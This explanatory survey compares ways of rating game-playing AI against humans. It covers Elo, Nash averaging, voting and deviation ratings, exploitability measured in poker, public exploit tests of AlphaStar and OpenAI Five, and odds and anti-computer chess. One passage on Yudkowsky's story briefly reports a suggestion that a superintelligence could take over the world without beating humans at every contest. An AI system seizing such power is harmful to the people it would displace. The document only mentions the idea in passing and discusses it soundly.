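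They compared nine voting methods on three properties: an agent that beats each of the others head to head comes first, near-copies of an agent don't change the ranking, and a winner chosen by two separate sets of voters is still chosen when the sets are combined. Only maximal lotteries had all three. This method works like Nash averaging, except that the payoff between two agents is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In their Atari data, the human's position depended on the voting method.

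Voting methods can also rank players who compete directly, by counting each game as a vote for its winner. The schedule again affects the result, because a player who wins 60 of 100 games against an opponent has a margin of 20, while one who wins 9 of 10 has a margin of 8. To make every pairing count equally, an evaluator has to adjust for the number of games first.

Lanctot and colleagues compared voting methods with Elo on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation. They ranked the players using most of the games, checked the ranking against 3,000 other games, and repeated this 50 times. Some voting methods had significantly lower error than Elo, though another did worse. The 52,958 players averaged only about four games each, so the result shows that voting can work with sparse data in this game but provides little evidence about cycles.

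### Deviation ratings

The 2025 paper by Marris and colleagues presents a rating method that is unaffected by copies in games with any number of players. The method again uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, but rates each strategy by how much a player would lose by always using it instead of following the joint plan. It first finds the possible plan that makes the smallest of these losses as large as possible. It fixes the ratings that this step determines, then repeats the step for the remaining strategies. Switching to an exact copy causes the same loss as switching to the original, and adding the copy doesn't change which losses are possible, so every rating stays the same.

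In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings match Nash averaging up to a constant. They therefore share its weakness when a result is close to 50%, and the example with the 50.1% chance produces the same jump.

The main difference appears when tasks are involved. In the Atari comparison that ranked the human seventh, two players each chose an agent and a third chose the game. The third player's reward was the difference between the two agents' scores, so it got no reward for choosing a game on which every agent failed. This avoids Nash averaging's tendency to put weight on a task simply because no agent does well on it.

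### Which method to use, and what to ask about a pool

The table compares the methods by what each keeps and gives up.

| Method | Do exact copies change the ratings? | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Yes, unless the table is additive | Predictions from few games | Individual matchups |
| Nash averaging | No | Sizes of advantages against the strongest opposition | Stability, control over weights |
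| Alpha-Rank | Yes | Cycles, games with many players | Sizes of advantages when α is high |
| Equilibrium ratings (2022) | They can | Games with many players, cooperation | Differences within a cycle |
| Maximal lotteries | No | Comparison without a common scale | Sizes of wins on each task |
| Deviation ratings | No | Games with many players, sizes of advantages | Stability, differences within a cycle |

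Elo suits forecasts of games between players who usually meet each other, and Marris and colleagues point out that it doesn't need results for every pair. Nash averaging and deviation ratings are better for a large collection of programs with many near-duplicates, provided every pair has played enough games. Voting suits tests whose scores have no common scale, and alpha-Rank suits questions about which strategies would survive if people kept copying successful ones. Multidimensional Elo can record the cycles, but Lanctot and colleagues note that copies of a program can distort it too.

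To place one AI among humans, the clearest starting point is its average score against a named group of people, with a stated weight for each person. That average answers a definite question, and readers who care about different opponents can reweight it if they have the results for each pairing. The same applies to any published rating, so a reader should ask:

- Which humans played which programs, and how many games did each pair play? The total number of games in the pool says almost nothing about the offset between the groups.
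- How many entries are versions of the same program, and how often did each one play?
- How far do the ratings move if we leave out one player or one family of programs and fit them again? A change larger than luck would explain is a sign that the table isn't additive.
- How did the publisher handle perfect scores and pairs that never met?
- Did any of the human opponents study the program and look for a way to beat it? Even Nash averaging can only choose opponents from the pool.

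## Measuring worst-case play in poker, StarCraft and Dota

A program's results against the opponents it has met don't show how it would do against the best possible opponent. Nobody can compute that opponent for a game as large as Go. Researchers can compute it for one form of poker, and the results show how far a program's record against people can be from its worst case, and how much a search for weaknesses can miss.

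### Three ways to look for the worst opponent

Once a program stops learning, finding its best response is like solving a puzzle for one player.

If the game is small enough, a computer can work through all of it and find the exact best response to a program's strategy. In poker one seat has an advantage, so the calculation averages the results from both seats to cancel it. That average is the program's exact exploitability.

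In larger games, researchers can restrict the best response to what a quick search can find, or train an opponent against the program by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for winning). In both cases, the opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because no opponent can win more on average than the best response. Neither method gives an upper bound, so if the opponent wins nothing, the program may be sound or the search or training may have been poor.

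Tests on very simple players, whose exploitability is known, show how much a search for weaknesses can miss. In no-limit poker where each player starts with 200 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets), a player who always calls loses about 50 big blinds a hand to the best response, which waits for all the cards and then bets everything if it is the favourite. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tried their search method on this player. The search won nothing when it could only fold or call, 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start, and the full 50 when it had to wait until the last round to bet.

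Timbers and colleagues compared that search method with an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, again in hold'em, and neither was always better. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found 69% of the true exploitability and the search found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the search found only 65%, because winning the most from random play requires planning several steps ahead.

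They also trained opponents against their own copy of AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go. In chess, the opponent learned to exploit a version saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. They think it failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. But the finished program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above its level 5 setting, so it was probably far from unbeatable.

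Training an opponent also takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day. In Leduc poker, a tiny game invented for research, the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, while training an opponent takes 150 seconds, so the exact method is better wherever it is possible.

### Limit hold'em, where the answer is exact

In hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones, with four rounds of betting. Heads-up means two players, and limit means the rules fix the size of each bet. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, which averages 750 mbb.

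Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, and computing an exact best response became practical only in 2011. Four years later, a team at the University of Alberta announced that it had essentially solved the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended account, describes how the team's program, Cepheus, repeatedly played against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, and chose among the actions with positive totals in proportion to their size. It reset negative totals to zero, so it could choose an action that had once looked bad as soon as that action proved useful. After Cepheus had run for 68.5 days on 200 computers, the best response to it won an average of only 0.986 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand.

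The team's threshold for "essentially solved" was 1 mbb. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With an edge of 1 mbb, that person would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind, even after playing the best response without a mistake.

The same calculation gives the exact exploitability of older programs. Bowling and colleagues also had each of them play two million hands against Cepheus.

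| Program | Loss to its best response (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The 2008 version would lose 235 mbb a hand to its best response, nearly five times the 50 mbb that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker player. Cepheus won only 22 mbb a hand from that version of Polaris, because Cepheus plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to an opponent's mistakes. A match against a nearly perfect player can therefore leave most of a program's weakness undetected.

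A program can do better against one opponent while becoming easier to exploit. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, but its exploitability rose from 267 to 441. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed a more detailed strategy but removed any guarantee about its worst-case performance.

People could also play Cepheus on a website. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of each player's hands and measured their results on the other half, so that luck in the ranking hands wouldn't affect the measured results. The top fifth lost 87 mbb a hand, more than any of the older programs did. The visitors may not have included any professionals. Polaris 2008 lost much less to Cepheus than the top fifth did, even though someone who knew Polaris's strategy could have beaten it heavily.

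### No-limit programs that would do better to fold

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of chips, and the game has about 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling therefore used a search called local best response, which requires information about how the program would act with each possible hand.

1. Start by treating all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely.
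2. After each action by the program, raise the probability of the hands with which it would often act that way and lower the others, using Bayes' rule.
3. For each available action, calculate the average result on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Take the action with the best result.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the search has a weak hand that would win 32% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is worth 3.2 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of its possible hands, and the search would beat the remaining hands 20% of the time, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips, so the search bluffs.

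Lisý and Bowling ran this search against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and one program of a different design. The table gives the search's average winnings in mbb per hand.

| What the search could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | All cards distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
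| Also bet the pot or everything, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,180 mbb a hand in its worst test, even after allowing for luck. That is over four times the 750 it would lose by folding every hand. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three in any match. Nothing in those results suggested that either program could lose so heavily. The winner wasn't tested, though Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

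Most of these programs' losses came from how they handle cards. To make the game small enough to solve, their designers group similar hands, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. The search instead uses the exact value of its own cards. It won thousands of mbb with bet sizes the programs were built to handle, so unfamiliar bet sizes can't be the main cause.

The program in the last column distinguishes all the cards but was built to handle only a few bet sizes. When the opponent may use only those sizes, an exact best response wins 90 mbb a hand, yet the search lost 536. Someone who saw only the search's loss might have called the program safe. With other bet sizes in the last two rounds, the search won 2,403. Giving the search more options doesn't always help it. Against Slumbot, the search with 56 bet sizes won 3,763 when it could bet only in the last two rounds but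 only 763 when it could bet from the start, because it tends to bet too much too early.

### Why professionals didn't find these weaknesses

Lisý and Bowling report no matches between these programs and professionals, so Polaris is the clearest case of a program that has beaten professionals and whose exploitability has been computed exactly. Timbers and colleagues call the no-limit programs DeepStack and Libratus strong because both beat professionals and use methods that converge to an equilibrium. But these methods converge only with enough computation, so convergence doesn't show how exploitable the versions that played the matches were.

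A professional has much less information than the search, which uses the program's strategy for each of the 1,326 possible private hands. The professional sees the program's cards only when a hand goes to a showdown, and otherwise has to guess them from its bets.

Luck also hides the feedback. The standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em is about 5 big blinds. If a professional tried a change of approach that would gain 50 mbb a hand, which is a professional's whole margin, the gain would only match the 95% margin of error after about 38,000 hands. At 200 hands an hour, testing that one idea would take about 190 hours, and no-limit results vary even more. A match against professionals therefore measures how a program does against good general play, with little time for anyone to adapt to it. Software with a copy of the program avoids this problem because it can play millions of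 hands.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind made the search for exploits part of training AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. It trained a league of agents rather than one program playing itself, and some of these agents, called exploiters, were trained to beat particular groups of others. Exploiters use the reinforcement learning method described above, but against targets that are still learning. When an exploiter finds a strategy that beats a leading agent, the leading agent can train against the exploiter until the strategy stops working.

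An exploiter doesn't need to be good at StarCraft in general. Czarnecki and colleagues cite the league's exploiters as an example of how training can produce a strategy that beats its assigned opponents but is very weak overall. An average over the league would undervalue such an agent, which may reveal more about a leading agent's weaknesses than a strong all-round rival does.

DeepMind's 2019 paper on AlphaStar rates the system at Grandmaster, the top tier of StarCraft II's ranked ladder. That rank reflects only AlphaStar's average results against the people it played. Training in a league with exploiter agents makes a simple trick less likely to beat AlphaStar, but only if those agents found the trick during training, and it doesn't produce a figure for exploitability.

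According to OpenAI (2019), AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private but lost its live match against one. A single game isn't enough to show whether the winner had found a weakness they could exploit again. Finding out requires the same people to play the same program many times, which OpenAI tried to arrange for its own program.

### OpenAI Five's public games

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, in which each team defends a base and each player controls a character called a hero. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on its side, and in April 2019 it won both games of a best-of-three match against OG, the reigning world champions. The match used a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without some items. OG was also no longer the best team, since Irpan (2019), in a blog post on the match, found it in 11th place in one ranking. But OpenAI Five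 had also beaten three other professional teams in private.

OpenAI then let anyone play against OpenAI Five for four days, saying it wanted to learn how far people could exploit the program. There was reason to expect they could. OpenAI knew that clever strategies beat its earlier program for one-against-one games, and Irpan recalls that visitors to a tournament had found several. After OG's defeat, OG's N0tail predicted that his team would win very reliably if it could play 50 games.

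*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Its win rate was 99.4%, but that includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some before play had properly begun. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the 4,117 games that people finished.

The repeat wins are more informative than the average win rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team won ten games. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. With the average team's chance of about 1%, this would practically never happen, so the team had found a way to beat the bot.

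Reports disagree about the other winners. Engadget reports that three more teams won three in a row, while GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* counts four teams with two consecutive wins and three with three. Based on the totals from Berner and colleagues, if one team won ten games, the other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them beat OpenAI Five more than once and at least 24 beat it exactly once. Some of those single wins may have been luck.

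According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team with ten wins used split-pushing, attacking buildings in different parts of the map while avoiding fights between whole teams. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five relied heavily on fights between whole teams. The team with ten wins also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape and attack again. Most people couldn't easily have copied these tactics. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500 and 63% of them were in the game's highest rank. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said the community had catalogued the program's weaknesses but found no exploit that was easy to carry out.

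That is a reasonable description of four days of play, but a limited test. The teams averaged only 2.3 games each, so most of the results come from people who had barely played against the program. N0tail's prediction was about a professional team with 50 games, and the average is almost no evidence about that. OpenAI Five's training also didn't include opponents meant to find its weaknesses. It played its current version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest, with random variation in heroes and items to prepare it for unusual situations.

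Berner and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a stronger opponent, Rerun, from scratch for two months with the final settings. It won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Since Rerun is one possible opponent, the best response must also win at least 98%, so OpenAI Five was close to maximally exploitable only weeks after it beat the world champions. Rerun may simply have been better at the game, so the result need not reflect a special weakness in OpenAI Five.

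### Mixing, practice and frozen programs

Because poker players can't see each other's cards, a program has to mix strong hands and bluffs in the right proportion when it bets, and its weakness may be only that the proportion is wrong. Suppose it bets 10 chips into a pot of 10 on the last round, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent has to risk 10 chips to win 20, so calling breaks even if a third of these bets are bluffs. If the program never bluffs, the opponent can fold every time and avoid losing more chips to its strong hands. If half of the bets are bluffs, calling every time gains an average of 5 chips per call.

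A person would need to call about 30 of these bets in the same situation to tell a half from a third with any confidence, and in no-limit poker the same situation rarely comes up twice. In chess or Go, both players see everything and good play requires no mixing. If a program always answers the same moves the same way, a line that beats it once will beat it every time. StarCraft and Dota also hide information, since players see only part of the map, so a completely predictable plan is risky. But the team could see within a single game whether split-pushing was working, without having to guess a hidden proportion. People can learn such a weakness much more easily.

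Practicing against a program helps only if the program stays the same. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the public games, so it could not adjust however often it lost to split-pushing. A human team would have tried something else. Brockman said the program could have learned to deal with invisibility, but that more training wouldn't remove weaknesses in its scripted parts. For example, fixed rules written by OpenAI decided the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor, so the public never got to test a retrained version.

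However, a program doesn't have to adapt to be safe from this kind of practice. Cepheus played a fixed strategy, which visitors to its website could inspect and play against for years. Even with perfect play, they would have won less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average.

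## Choosing between average results, worst-case results and perfect play

Average results and exploitability can rank two players in opposite orders, as they do for Greenberg and the random player in rock-paper-scissors. Anyone who calls a program "stronger" has to choose between these measures. In chess, a third measure is how close a program comes to perfect play.

### The case for average results

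Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a story on the forum LessWrong, defends ratings. The story is mainly about whether an AI could be far more intelligent than people, but it starts with chess. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small town, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman named Tessa points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance against someone rated 2400, and his rating is lower. Humman replies that no single number can sum up his style. He argues that some players are better at one tactic and some at another, and that among "top-tier" players like himself, nobody is simply better than anyone else.

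Tessa answers that a rating requires only that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. It doesn't require every player to have one number inside their head. In chess, this pattern mostly holds among clearly unequal players, though it didn't have to.

She then explains the rating gap by comparing the two players' likely moves in every possible position. The town's best player would choose a better move than Humman in perhaps 90% of positions and a worse one in a few. The gap reflects the overall direction of these small differences, weighted by how often each position comes up when the two play. On this view, having some strengths that a better player lacks doesn't make Humman that player's equal. Tessa applies the same reasoning to AI, and doubts that a superintelligence would need to beat every human at every mental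 contest to take over the world.

A reader commenting on the story explains why style seems to matter more than it does. Between two players picked at random, the difference in skill is usually much larger than any effect of style. Style decides who is the favourite mainly when players have already been selected for similar strength, as in a rating bracket.

If ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 points, and style shifts each pairing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50 points, style makes the lower-rated player the favourite in about 4% of random pairings. If the standard deviation of the ratings is only 20 points, that share rises to about 34%.

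The same reader expects more cyclic matchups at the top of human chess, because selection is strongest there. Different people are the best at slow chess, blitz and Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), while the best player in a small club would probably win at all three. Another reader uses the spinning-top picture to argue that cycles become rarer as skill increases. Both could be right, because the narrow top of that picture represents near-perfect play, and human champions may all be far from that.

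A program rated 500 points above every human would still be heavily favored if an opponent's style shifted the matchup by 50 points. But an exploit, like the one people learned to use against a Go program, can shift a matchup by far more than 500 points.

### Can a move be better whoever the opponent is?

Tessa's explanation assumes that one move can be better than another in a given position. A commenter on Yudkowsky's story objects that this begs the question, because a knight move might be good against players who prefer slow manoeuvring and bad against players who look for tactics. If so, there is no fixed set of small differences to add up.

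apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) develops the objection in a sequel to the story. Elite players sometimes choose an opening that a chess engine scores as 0.3 pawns worse, because the opponent is unlikely to have prepared for it. In blitz, some will give up half a pawn or more to reach a complicated position that they expect to handle better. Players also steer games towards positions that suit them. Whether the town's best player could play Humman's favourite opening as well as Humman does is irrelevant, since he only has to play well against it.

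These objections weaken Tessa's explanation of why ratings work, but not her claim that they do work, which is based on Elo's record of predicting games. Both critics accept that Elo is useful in practice.

### Zermelo's theorem

Perfect play offers an answer to the first objection. Ernst Zermelo published a paper on chess in 1913, and according to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* he considered two-player games without chance, with strictly opposed interests and a finite number of positions. MacTutor also warns that modern writers often misreport what he proved. The theorem that now carries his name applies to games in which both players see everything and every game must end. The usual modern proof works backwards:

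1. Label every finished position as a win, a draw or a loss for the player whose turn it would be.
2. Label an earlier position a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Label it a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Label it a draw otherwise, and continue back to the start of the game.

For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters wins at once. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. With four counters, taking one therefore wins and taking two loses. Taking two is a mistake against any opponent, even a careless one who fails to take the last two counters.

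The same holds in chess. A move is an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. No move can improve the true value of a position, and in a lost position no move can make it worse. One reply to the objection about the knight move is that, by this standard, the move is bad if it loses to correct tactical play, and a player who responds with slow manoeuvring has made a bad move too. But if both candidate moves keep the draw, their true values are equal, and the objection still stands.

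This measure is also hard to apply. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines errors in this way but points out that neither people nor engines can work out the true value of most chess positions. The study therefore uses only positions with few pieces left, for which endgame tablebases list the exact values.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's story, one reader cites the minimax theorem as proof that chess has an unbeatable strategy, and another replies that Zermelo's theorem is the simpler reference. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers a wider class of games, including those with hidden information or simultaneous moves. It guarantees each side a minimum average result, though a player may have to choose moves at random to secure it.

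In some games, we can't judge a single move without knowing how the opponent plays. This is true of throwing "paper" in rock-paper-scissors and of bluffing in poker, although folding an unbeatable poker hand is bad against everyone. Perfect play in chess needs no randomness, and its guarantee holds in every game.

### Two programs that nobody can beat

A reader of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* gives a counterexample to perfect play as a measure of strength. Two imaginary programs, A and B, know the true value of every position and never make it worse. Among the moves that preserve this value, A picks the one that creates the hardest problems for people. B resigns whenever its position is lost and offers a draw whenever it is drawn. If the opponent refuses, B heads for positions where the opponent has the fewest chances to go wrong.

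If chess is a draw with perfect play, which nobody has proved, neither program can lose, so both have zero exploitability and they draw with each other. The reader expects A to beat humans every time and B to draw with them every time.

B draws with everyone only if its opponents accept the draw offer or avoid losing mistakes. If a novice refuses the draw and then makes a losing mistake, B has a won position and, under its rule, can't give up the win. In a second version of the example, B always plays the worst move that keeps the position's true value. It would give away pieces until the position was barely a draw, but it would still beat a novice who then blundered.

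If everyone accepts B's draw offers, B will be rated 800 in a club where everyone is rated 800, and 2600 among grandmasters rated 2600. If A scores 95% against those grandmasters, its rating will be about 3110. The reader's guess that B might never reach 1000 on a chess website is plausible if B starts below 1000, because a site that matches players of similar rating would leave a player who always draws close to its starting rating.

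Perfect play guarantees a minimum result, but how much a program wins against opponents who make mistakes depends on which mistakes they make and how often the program gives them the chance. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2024) argues that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result, which may depend on the opponent. For example, he would rather allow a brilliant forced checkmate than give up a rook, because even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate, while giving up the rook amounts to resigning.

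apriiori goes further and argues that a losing move can be a better choice than a winning one. The winning line may be long, start with a queen sacrifice and fail completely after one slip, while the refutation of the losing move may be something no human would see. apriiori guesses that such cases are exceptions in high-level play but not freakish ones. Outside the endgame, nobody can check.

### Programs that start a piece down

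Giving odds means starting the game without one of your pieces. Kaufman and other developers run versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine, that give odds to people on the website Lichess. Most of these bots combine networks trained for odds games with a setting called search contempt. In chess programming, contempt means choosing moves as if the opponent were the weaker player. *Search-contempt* (2025), which proposes a search method for training chess engines, credits the odds-chess developers as its inspiration.

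The bot is missing a rook, so its position is almost certainly lost against perfect play. Its results against people can distinguish it from a program that resigns at once, but Zermelo's standard can't, because none of the bot's moves can count as an error until the human makes one.

| Opponent and date | Bot's handicap | Time per player | Bot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Slow | 3–4 with one game left |
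| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, later match | Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, from February 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |

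The Benjamin score comes from a report by Kaufman, quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin had long experience of serious matches against engines, and with a 4–3 lead he was sure of at least half the points. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports both of Nakamura's scores and his drawn bullet match, played at an even faster time limit, against a bot without its queen. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to help him much more than the missing knight did.

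The human's thinking time matters a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the rook-odds bot a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, where the bot itself still played at blitz speed. Its rating against the titled players there was higher, at 2417, although with only 17 games that figure has a standard error of about 70 points. Leela Chess Zero says the bots normally perform better against stronger players. Their settings treat each opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes well for the human, the bot often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players take while stronger ones play on.

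The Jerusalem games also show that an average of move quality can reveal little. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on the engine Stockfish. No human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with scores of 90% to 92%. The bot kept the position complicated until one serious error made the game close.

The score against Xiong comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games, with the bot missing its queen and the human missing a knight. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so they allowed an extra second per move. Xiong then won the prize, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best player, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score. Xiong said that playing many earlier games against the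 queen-odds bot had helped.

None of these matches shows what an ordinary engine would have scored with the same handicap against the same people. The closest comparison is Smerdon's 5–1 win over the engine Komodo with knight odds, reported in the title of a 2020 article in the *‘AI chess’ directory*. Komodo was one of the strongest engines in the world in play against other programs. But the gap between that score and Nakamura's 2–14 could also come from differences in players, hardware and time limits.

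### Anti-computer chess

People have also found ways to do better against engines than their ratings would predict. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes a three-minute game from 2008 between Nakamura and Rybka, the top engine at the time. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns blocked the whole board, then gave up both his rooks for less valuable pieces. Rooks are almost useless on a blocked board, but Rybka's evaluation still favored Rybka. A chess game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As that limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid the draw. This was a serious error, and Nakamura broke through and won in 271 moves.

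Copeland, who watched such games live, recalls with some caution that Nakamura and other masters first learned to draw by closing the position, then found ways to win by trial and error. Rybka repeated the same mistakes because it couldn't learn from earlier games. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* describes a similar weakness. Milov, with an extra pawn and a closed position, slowly built an attack while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late. He won the match 4.5–3.5, but with a handicap in his favour.

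Nakamura's win proves that Rybka had this weakness, but it doesn't show that he was the stronger player on average, because Copeland picked one memorable game from many. The method also stopped working as engines improved. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Stockfish later beat Nakamura 3–1, although he had Rybka's help in two of the games and an extra pawn in the others. He lost two games by trying to win positions he could have drawn.

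### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Average results against similar opponents under the same conditions are the right measure for predicting a match. Suppose a grandmaster rated 2600 is about to play slow games against the bot that gives rook odds. The bot's blitz performance of 2909 would predict that it scores 86%, while its Jerusalem performance of 2321 would predict 17%. Knowing how far the bot is from perfect play would not help predict the score.

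If opponents can study a system, its past average can be badly out of date. Suppose a program scores 95% against people who don't know its weakness and 5% against those who do. If a share s of its opponents know the weakness, its average score is 95% − 90% × s. At s = 50%, the average is 50%. A program that scores 80% against everyone becomes the better choice once more than a sixth of opponents know the first program's weakness.

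The worst case therefore matters more when an exploit is easy to teach and the program stays the same. apriiori suggests that someone could in principle memorise a winning line against any engine that always repeats its moves, unless the engine can already draw against perfect play. Some randomness makes memorising harder, but a general plan such as closing the position doesn't depend on exact moves. Before relying on such a system, its owner should let skilled people practise against the version that will be used, and should also train programs to beat it. Program B is perfectly safe but wins almost nothing, so the worst case can't be the only criterion. The owner still needs average results to choose among systems that are safe enough.

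The date of a milestone depends on which claim it refers to. "Programs beat the best humans on average" can have a fairly clear date, because it rests on matches under known conditions. "No human can win a game" is harder to date, because one new win can overturn it. *Just how good are modern chess computers* claims that by 2016, nobody had won a game against a top program for almost a decade. Nakamura beat Rybka in a three-minute online game in 2008, so even the approximate date depends on whether such games count.

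Handicap matches give further dates for when AI overtook humans. By 2025, a program could start without a rook and still beat top grandmasters at blitz, but the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess the same handicap makes an even match with a player rated about 2400. No date can be given for perfect play, because nobody knows whether the starting position is a win, draw or loss with best play.

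## Deciding whether a human range exists, with a worked example

To claim that a program has passed the human range, we have to assume that people can be ordered by skill from weakest to strongest, and that the program has a place in the same order. The second assumption can fail badly even when the first is almost exactly true.

### Four definitions

"Above the human range" can mean different things, depending on how we define the range.

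1. **An interval of ratings.** The range runs from the lowest human rating to the highest, and an AI is above it if its rating is higher than anyone's.
2. **A head-to-head order.** An AI is above the range only if it usually beats every human, with each person playing as they do now.
3. **A worst case.** An AI is above the range only if it would still usually beat every human after they had studied it and looked for its weaknesses.
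4. **A profile.** We list the AI's results against each type of opponent without combining them into one order, so no position counts as above or below.

The third definition is incomplete until we state how long people may study the program and what access they have to it.

### Four invented players

The numbers in the table below are invented. The expert is the best of the three people at ordinary play, and the specialist is a weaker player who has learned a weakness of the AI. Each entry is the row player's chance of beating the column player.

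| | vs AI | vs specialist | vs expert | vs novice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 20% | 95% | 99% | 0.71 |
| Specialist | 80% | – | 30% | 85% | 0.65 |
| Expert | 5% | 70% | – | 90% | 0.55 |
| Novice | 1% | 15% | 10% | – | 0.09 |

The AI's rating is above the human range. If all pairs meet equally often and the novice's rating is set to zero, the Elo ratings are 462 for the AI, 421 for the specialist and 357 for the expert. These ratings imply that the AI should beat the specialist 56% of the time, but the specialist beats the AI 80% of the time.

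Now suppose four more people learn to play exactly as the specialist does, so the pool has five specialists. The AI's average falls to 0.42, below the expert's 0.64 and the specialists' 0.56. The expert is now at about 400 points, the specialists at 352 and the AI at 256. The AI has dropped from above the human range to inside it, although none of its matchups has changed.

The top of the range also depends on whether the AI is in the pool. If we rate only the three people, the expert is at 415 and the specialist is at 281. When we add the AI, the specialist moves to the top, because the specialist usually beats the AI and the expert almost always loses to it. We could avoid this by fixing the human ratings first and then rating the AI from its games against people. But the AI's rating would then be 926 if we used only its games against the expert, and 40 if we used only its games against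 the specialist. That difference is more than twice the width of the human range, which is 415 points.

The AI has no consistent place in the head-to-head order of the three people. The expert beats the specialist, and both beat the novice. The AI beats the expert, which would put it above all three, but it loses to the specialist, which would put it below the specialist.

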